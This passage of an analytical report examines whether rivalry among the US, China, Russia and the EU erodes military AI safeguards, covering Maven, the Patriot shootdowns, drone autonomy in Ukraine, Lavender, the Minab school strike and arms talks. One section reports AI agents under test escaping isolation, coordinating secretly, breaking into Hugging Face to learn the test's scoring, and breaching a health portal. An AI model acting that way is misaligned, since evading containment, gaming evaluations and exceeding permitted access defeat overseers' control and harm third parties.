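On 25 March 2025, six days after the EU's white paper, NATO completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir. NATO's military headquarters in Belgium wanted the system for combining intelligence, finding targets and planning, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement by the alliance's communications agency, NCIA. The purchase was one of the fastest in NATO's history, completed six months after the requirements were first set out. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that it came during disputes over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance.

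At least for the command system, fear of Russia outweighed fear of dependence, and NATO bought Maven without a competition instead of waiting for a European product. A spokesperson for the headquarters told Janes that Maven was already in use across nine member nations, so it was an obvious choice for a buyer in a hurry. Switching to another system becomes harder with each headquarters that adopts Maven, because staff learn its methods and feed it their data.

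Such dependence carries a risk that testing cannot remove. Chatham House reports that more governments see reliance on others for AI as a serious vulnerability in a hostile world. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since shown that the US government may turn against a supplier in the middle of its work, and European officers who used that supplier's products would have no say. Poland is managing the risk by combining European funding with an American system. It was allotted the largest share of the SAFE loans, about €43.7 billion, and has also bought Maven.

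It is harder to tell whether NATO bought Maven too fast to be safe. Spending six months buying a product already tested through years of American use is not reckless. But Janes reported that Vice Admiral Morley said NATO was only "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and called for care over how data goes in and out. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO exercises, was training its first selected staff that August, several months after the headquarters expected to begin using the system. This timing suggests that NATO bought the software first and worked out much of its use afterwards. It does not prove that untrained people were using Maven, because the centre does not direct operations.

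### Whether a lagging power cuts safety

Copying is the clearest pattern in Russia's approach. Rubicon has a reverse-engineering group that takes captured equipment apart to learn how it works. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) finds that Ukraine usually innovates first and that Russia then copies what works and produces it on a large scale. Copying can be safer than inventing because someone else has already discovered many of the faults, but it can also spread a weapon before the copier understands its limits.

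Russia has also specialised in small models that guide drones, and its safeguards look weakest there. Some contract soldiers receive only three weeks of training before they fight, and Rubicon has lowered its standards to grow. The government's March 2026 draft law would regulate civilian AI from September 2027 but exempt defence and security. The EU made the same exemption, but European armies answer to parliaments and courts that can challenge them, while Russian commanders face much less such oversight.

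These facts support the claim that Russia accepts more risk in order to deploy systems sooner, but they do not show that it does so because of a race with the United States, China or the EU. Russia is close behind Ukraine in drones, which is the position *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes as dangerous, but it may be too far behind in frontier AI for rushing to help.

In November Putin called for rules defining what AI agents may not do without human supervision, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). He also wanted insurance for their errors, which suggests that he had businesses in mind rather than weapons.

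The EU, by contrast, does seek rules, and it sometimes makes funding depend on them, as the Defence Fund's condition shows. The European Parliament has repeatedly asked for a ban on lethal weapons without meaningful human control. But a power that is behind also has a selfish reason to want limits, since they would hold back the leaders more. European governments' commitment to such limits will be tested once their own companies can sell these weapons, and Helsing and its competitors are bringing that closer.

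There is little sign so far that the EU has lowered its safety standards for weapons. In June 2025 the Commission proposed that authorities decide on permits for defence projects within 60 days, but this would affect factories and test sites more than software. European governments have mostly responded to falling behind the United States by buying American systems while funding a replacement. That leaves much of the testing to Palantir and the US armed forces, although the Pentagon has cut back its testing office.

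## What has been observed in war and in accidents

To link an accident to a race, investigators would have to show that someone shortened or removed a safeguard and did so because of a rival. They can often establish the change to the safeguard. The motive is much harder to establish, because an army at war hurries to beat the enemy it is fighting, regardless of what its competitors elsewhere are building.

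### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-investigated failures of an automated weapon in war happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot's computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky, and the system can wait for an operator to fire or fire by itself.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the classification rules were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a second type of identification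 signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to rely on a radio relay through another battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

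On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that they could not fire without a further step. This safeguard depended on everyone remembering which mode the computer was in. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

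The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the Patriots had faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights. It judged that so much automation suited a heavy missile attack, and recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the accidents, blamed both uncritical trust in the automation and training that relied too heavily on drills. He added that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem but nobody had properly fixed it.

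Haste weakened the safeguards around the Tornado, since the battery went into action without its own communications equipment. But the army was hurrying to meet Iraqi missiles at the start of an invasion, and no competitor's technology was involved. Rivalry may have contributed earlier and less directly. An army that automates its defences for the heaviest attack it can imagine may later use them against a weak enemy, with many of its own aircraft overhead.

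### Drones in Ukraine

Most attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot, who watches video from the drone and steers it into the target. Jammers near the target can drown out the signal, and the drone may also lose it when it drops behind trees or buildings. Russia had run into this problem before the war. An armed robotic vehicle that it was testing in Syria by 2018 lost its signal and missed its targets, according to The Indian Express.

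The usual remedy is to automate only the final approach. The pilot picks a target, and a small computer on the drone follows that patch of the image and steers the last few hundred metres. Videos and captured drones confirm that both sides use this method. Some drones also have target recognition, in which software marks objects that look like vehicles and the pilot chooses among them. A drone with free selection searches an area and attacks whatever matches its instructions, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

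Claims that drones choose their own targets are harder to check. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had already made a few attacks without human oversight. No independent investigator has published evidence of any of these attacks. American officials told reporters that Russia is building versions of the Lancet, originally a piloted drone, that can circle and pick their own targets. Wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved an attack. Russia's V2U drone is better evidence, because its later versions have no modem through which a person could have approved an attack.

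A shortage of pilots also encourages automation. The defence analyst John Arquilla wrote in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026) that Ukraine makes thousands more drones than it has trained operators for. One person therefore often guides several drones to the battle area and identifies targets, then leaves the strike to the software. Steckler found that same month that drone autonomy still requires significant pilot involvement. The two accounts are compatible if automation has mostly taken over the last part of the flight and people still find and choose the targets.

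The military gain from automating that last part seems to be large. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At 15 per cent an army needs nearly seven drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs fewer than one and a half. Bondar relied partly on Ukrainian officials and developers, who have reasons to favour the technology. The figures are also of little use for judging safety, because a drone that hits a bus counts as a miss, just like one that crashes in an empty field. Neither army publishes how often its drones attack the wrong thing.

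Official reports of success can be unreliable too. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled into Russia. Ukraine's security service said the drones had hit 41 aircraft, and that software had taken over when a drone lost its signal. American officials estimated that about 20 aircraft had been hit and about 10 destroyed.

Human control of a drone protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in the Kherson region, and that these killings were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on video. Deaths like these should not be counted in a software error rate.

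Russia and Ukraine copy each other's designs within months. In early 2024 Russia began to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, and by the end of that year Ukrainian companies were supplying their own. Designs also spread beyond the two armies. Iran supplied its Shahed drone to Russia, and the United States has since produced a copy called LUCAS (Breaking Defense, *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history*, 2026).

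The war in Ukraine is the clearest case of an army giving up a safeguard because of a rival's action. When a drone's final approach is automated, a pilot who loses the signal can no longer call off the attack in its last seconds. Both sides accept this because the enemy jams their signals. The loss of safety may be small, since a jammed drone without such software can crash anywhere. Jamming also does not force an army to automate, because a fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot in control, though it adds weight and limits range. This is a real race, but it is between Russia and Ukraine rather than among the four powers.

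### Review times in Gaza

The most direct testimony about how long people spend checking a machine's suggestions comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews by Yuval Abraham with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants, and had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The rules did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind the rating.

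By this account, the army allowed the practice after checking several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. If the same rate applied to all 37,000, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army denied working this way. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must independently confirm that each target is lawful. The account of six anonymous officers cannot establish what the whole army did, but it is detailed, and the army has not published review times that would refute it.

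Another program, Gospel, recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war this kind of software produced 100 a day. Arquilla argues that officers tend to defer to such recommendations, and links this deference to the deaths of tens of thousands of people. No one can separate the software's contribution to these deaths from that of the army's other choices, including how many civilian deaths it would accept in an attack on one militant.

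If the officers' testimony is right, the army drastically shortened a safeguard under pressure from commanders who wanted more targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Hamas had no comparable software, so the army was not responding to a rival's computers.

### What the software did in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. More than 1,000 were struck on the first day.

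Maven, which included Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them by importance and assessed the damage afterwards, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven replaced the eight or nine systems that commanders had previously consulted. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, but officials told the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) that much of this work now took several minutes.

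Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets the software found. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) repeats a report that the software suggested hundreds. The United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, and many others came from Israeli intelligence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed ones are already on its lists. The software may therefore have done more to sort and schedule targets than to discover them. *Operational Integration of AI and Cyber*, from the Israeli institute ICT, says AI helped make the rate of strikes possible, but also mentions better resupply.

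People still had to select every target. Intelligence staff keep lists of places not to strike, such as schools, according to Defense One (2026). A three-star officer usually gives approval. Reviewers would normally check a fixed target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

How long reviewers spent on each target in this war is unknown. Arquilla puts the number of targets in the opening weeks at around 500 a day, which would leave just under three minutes for each. That figure divides the 1,440 minutes in a day by 500, so it would match the actual review time only if one person examined every target in turn, day and night. Thirty reviewers sharing the work around the clock would have had 86 minutes per target. The 20-second figure from Gaza, by contrast, is one officer's account of his own work.

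### The school in Minab

On the first morning, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed that by about 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Targeting staff relied on images about seven years old that did not show a school, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

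In the first explanations, the software was not at fault. In March, former military officials told Albergotti that people had caused the error by overlooking changes in the images and failing to record public information about the school. An internet search could have prevented the error. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company makes semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, had no inside knowledge of the case but told Military Times that the weapon appeared to have struck the coordinates it was given.

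Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be accurate. Maven did not create the wrong label, but people who expected it to catch such mistakes had less reason to look for them. Missing a mistake because the software did not flag it is an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the aircraft experiments did not test.

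Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. But better warnings might not have saved the school. CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said senior commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency".

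After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 per cent before the war, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. These reviews were never compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

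A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The mission found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It also said that American forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Earlier anonymous accounts said instead that the building had been listed as a factory or mistaken for a nearby arms depot, so it is still unclear what the planners thought they were hitting.

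The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its report, which an outside general submitted to Central Command in April. Officials said the case needed further study because the failures went back years. In October, however, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the midterms at the earliest. Most of what is known about Maven's part in the strike comes from anonymous officials describing the unpublished report, and some of them may have reason to shift blame towards or away from the software.

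On the evidence so far, commanders shortened the checks and bypassed warnings, and the Pentagon had already removed most of a specialist review. The hurry came from a demand for an overwhelming first day to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Iran was an enemy but did not compete with the United States in military computing. Competition with China may have helped make Maven central to targeting sooner, but no published account connects it to the cuts in civilian protection or to the decisions about Minab.

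### Whether AI-aided air power failed

Arquilla argues that the whole campaign failed, and that AI could not have saved it. Bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war by itself. It didn't in Korea or Vietnam, and in Afghanistan in 2001 the Taliban held out until American aircraft began to support local fighters on the ground. He thinks the Air Force wants AI mainly because it is obsessed with a high tempo of operations, and that AI would be more useful for helping troops in battle, maintaining aircraft and managing supplies.

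Admiral Cooper told Congress that Central Command had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. His testimony contradicted reports of intelligence assessments that Iran still had most of its missile capacity, according to Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) adds that Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones during the campaign and kept control of the Strait of Hormuz.

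Others defend air power but not the result. In Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, which Small Wars Journal summarises, Schmitt argues that bombing is still useful in the right conditions, but that the United States wasted the advantage of its fast first strikes by not following them up, which gave Iran time to adapt. The retired Air Force colonel Maximilian Bremer and the scholar Kelly Grieco write in Breaking Defense that the strikes worked as designed, but that the United States still lost because it had no serious plan to stop cheap drones, which were enough to keep ships out of the strait.

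Arquilla argues persuasively that AI did not fix an old problem with strategic bombing, but he has not shown that AI made the problem worse, since earlier campaigns failed without it. His critics partly agree with him on a point that matters more for the race. The United States had a large lead over Iran in targeting software, which made its campaign much faster but did not bring the outcome it wanted. A government that gives up safeguards for speed should therefore not assume that speed will win the war.

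### An attack by agents under test

The models that armies are adopting can also cause trouble before anyone deploys them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Klare notes that the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI, among other companies, to replace Anthropic, so the incident is relevant to military plans for agents that help run battles. But it is weak evidence about a targeting program in which people approve each step, because these agents were given hacking tasks and much more freedom. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's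 safeguards were inadequate, but it is not publicly known whether the company had weakened them to keep up with a competitor.

### The missing denominator

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the total number of uses, and armies rarely publish the total. The Patriot is an exception, but its failure rate depends on which total is used. The batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of these engagements were against friendly aircraft, which would worry an officer about to approve a launch. But they shot down only two aircraft in about 41,000 friendly flights, or one in 20,500, which might reassure a pilot about to take off.

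For Maven, nobody outside the Pentagon can calculate either kind of rate. Arquilla counts nearly two dozen schools hit besides Minab, and ten hospitals. Set against 13,000 American targets, that is about a quarter of one per cent, but the figure means very little because some of those buildings may have been hit by Israel or damaged by strikes on something nearby, and a mistaken attack on an ordinary house would probably not be counted. A useful calculation would need the number of targets the software recommended, the number that people rejected, and the number of the rest that turned out to be wrong. It would also need the same figures for targets people chose without the software.

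Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which occasionally cause terrible accidents but, in his view, have far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers because companies report how many miles their cars have driven, but armies report nothing similar. Albergotti also notes that automation allows more strikes, so more people could die even if accuracy improves. If an army cuts its error rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent but goes from 1,000 strikes to 3,000, its mistakes rise from 10 to 15.

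The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Minab became known because the victims were children, because parents and rescuers were at the scene, and because anyone could buy satellite images of the site. Journalists might never learn of an error that killed a few people in a remote place, or of a dangerous recommendation that an alert officer rejected. A careful investigation of one strike can show how a safeguard failed that day, but not how often it works.

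Of the four powers, only the United States and Russia have used this technology in major wars, where journalists and enemies look for its failures. The lack of reported accidents with Chinese targeting software is therefore no reason to think it is safer than Maven.

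## The record of negotiations

Armies reveal little about how they use software, but governments have to take a position when someone proposes limiting that use. A refusal suggests that a government expects to need what the limit would forbid. Acceptance is weaker evidence of a government's intentions, because some limits forbid only what it had no plans to do.

### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

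From 16 to 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel objected, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that negotiations begin. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, so in the early hours of the last day they accepted a compromise. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, A News reports.

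UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a significant achievement, because a binding treaty remains possible. The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which asked the experts only for "elements of an instrument". But the experts also work by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a draft in 2028, as they blocked negotiations in 2026.

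RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* relays a Guardian report in which diplomats accused the Russian delegation of dragging out the discussions in bad faith. They said the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. Neither government wanted a treaty, and both had taken much the same position at the previous review conference, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. That conference was in December 2021, when Joe Biden was president. American opposition to binding rules is therefore older than Hegseth's order to accelerate, and China's 2025 parade cannot explain it.

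An earlier dispute over the draft reveals more about what the two powers want to keep. RBC-Ukraine reported in September that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. One officer said that such a check took about 20 seconds in Gaza. An exception for missile defence would have met a reasonable objection to the requirement, that a crew facing incoming missiles may not have time for the check.

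The European Union sought an ambitious mandate, but its members were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries that proposed negotiations, while France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France and Germany may be acting partly to protect their own industries, which include Mistral and Helsing, but they had already proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty in 2017, before either company existed.

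### What China would ban

China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to, RBC-Ukraine reports. How much it would give up depends on which weapons the protocol covered. In papers submitted to the CCW in 2018 and 2022, China described the weapons it considers unacceptable by five characteristics:

- they are lethal
- no person controls them at any point in their task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
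- they kill indiscriminately
- they learn from their surroundings and develop in ways people did not expect

If a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban, hardly any army would want to buy a banned weapon. Russia's V2U drone would probably be exempt. Operators can't call back its later versions, but there is no evidence that the drone learns new behaviour in flight, and it looks for particular kinds of target. China's 2022 paper also described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time, which is not true of the V2U. The drone therefore fits neither of China's categories, and Beijing could decide later how to treat such weapons.

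China would give up very little under a ban this narrow. It may still be sincere in supporting one, since the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a weapon that nobody can stop.

### UN votes and the summit in Spain

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single power can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against it, and China abstained, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. The United States had supported similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

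In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument. A News takes the figure from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The UN has 193 members, so at most 30 opposed the call, abstained or did not vote. The total does not show how the EU's 27 members voted, and published accounts of their votes contradict one another.

The United States has also declined to sign a non-binding text. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, but only 35 signed its declaration, which called for human responsibility, clear chains of command and thorough testing. France and Germany signed, while the United States and China declined. Both had endorsed the declaration of the first such summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the next one, in Seoul in 2024,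 but China did not. The Spanish text was more detailed than the earlier ones, which may explain some of the refusals. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said at the summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

China has since supported more general rules. In a joint statement with the Netherlands in November, it backed international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to Sada El-Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The American government has become less willing to sign such texts since 2024, while China signs or abstains depending on the wording.

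### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions.

The difference in wording matters because software can influence a launch decision without making it. If an AI model classified radar signals as an attack and alerted a president, the president would still decide whether to launch, as the Lima statement requires. Under the 2022 promise, people would also have to stay involved in assessing the warning. In 1983, Petrov prevented a possible disaster at that stage, before any leader had to decide.

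Russia has also said that people will stay in control. Its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but sets no limits on the software that informs him. Perimeter complicates the promise because the human officers in its bunker would depend on sensors for almost everything they knew.

Outsiders cannot check these promises. Inspectors can count missiles in their silos, but a state would have to open its most secret computers to show that no program could launch them, and it could install a different program after the inspectors left. A false promise might be exposed by a defector, a leak or an accident. The promises still have some value because they give officers and engineers an official reason to object to a design that removes people from the launch decision.

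In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three leaders announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. China rejects such talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February, according to National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges*.

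### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 led the United States and China to agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

A few days earlier, the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that one had breached a government health data portal. Without such notice, Beijing might mistake an accidental breach of Chinese systems for a deliberate attack.

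For the planned US-China AI incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, the consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The White House accord with companies is only voluntary. He says the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

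The US-China dialogue on AI is part of the two countries' trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it and held a first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent expected the November round to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports. On the Chinese side, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state media, listed a common definition of serious risks, rules for reporting incidents, and the inclusion of more countries. It called for deadlines for reports and consequences for failing to report.

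It is unclear whether that round took place. The Straits Times article treated the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the November talks, but *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave 27 November as the date of a separate session. No public account of that session had appeared by early December.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) China's account was vaguer. Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains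 under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, the understanding would change little. The American campaign against Iran would have complied because people launched it, however little time reviewers spent on each of its 13,000 targets. A drone that chose its own targets could also comply if a general had ordered the offensive.

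The memorandum between the armed forces was still unfinished on 3 December. Progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Defence officials nevertheless discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss avoiding dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. These talks are the most relevant to a collision between two drones near Taiwan.

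### Why crisis channels come more easily than limits

A government that agrees to a crisis channel keeps all its weapons and software and does not have to admit inspectors. If the other side doesn't use the channel, the government loses almost nothing. Agreeing to a limit is much riskier, because a state that obeys it may fall behind a rival that secretly does not. In the models of verified restraint, the cost of inspection can also make an agreement on limits impossible.

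| Agreement or proposal | What a power would give up | What its rival would need to check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Some secrecy about accidents | Whether it reports them | Agreed, with no public definition of an incident |
| Memorandum on military crises | No weapons or software | Whether someone answers | Unfinished |
| Human involvement in major operations | Perhaps some speed | How its command posts work | Announced by Bessent, with no written text |
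| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Some weapons or ways of using them | The software in each weapon | Experts to draft an instrument by 2028 |
| Limits on nuclear arsenals | Warheads and launchers | Their number | No talks planned |

In the Cold War, too, an agreement on communication came before limits on missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, but did not limit the number of their nuclear missiles until 1972. By then each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to let inspectors in. Software can't be counted by satellite, so limits on military AI may take much longer.

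A communication channel can also fail during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Using a channel for AI incidents would be even harder for a government, because it might have to admit within hours that it had lost control of its own system.

Arguably, these channels give both governments cover to continue racing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that at the September summit Trump said the United States would not put on the brakes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks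 jointly while keeping its technological lead.

The Geneva conference is the most direct evidence for this reading. American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control, but still declined a binding treaty. An unwritten promise may have made that refusal easier to defend, but it was not the cause, since the United States had taken the same position in 2021. Trump also says openly that whoever wins in AI wins, so he has little need to disguise the race.

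A more plausible danger is that leaders take greater risks because they trust the channel to get them out of trouble, much as states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* may use a safer technology more recklessly. The channels are still worth having because, when they work, they give leaders time to ask whether an attack was an accident, and faster weapons tend to take that time away. But they are not evidence that either power has slowed down.

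### Promises and conduct

Votes and declarations are poor evidence of how armies behave. The United States opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons but has a detailed directive on them. A country with no such weapons can vote for a ban without changing anything its army does. Diplomats may also reject a text for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as dislike of the UN or a dispute over which countries may attend.

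A government that feels threatened may leave even a binding treaty. Campaigners often cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines as a model, because willing states negotiated it without the great powers. In 2025 five EU members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) began to withdraw from it, citing the Russian threat. They withdrew openly and with the six months' notice that the treaty requires, whereas a government could loosen its rules for targeting software in secret and within a day.
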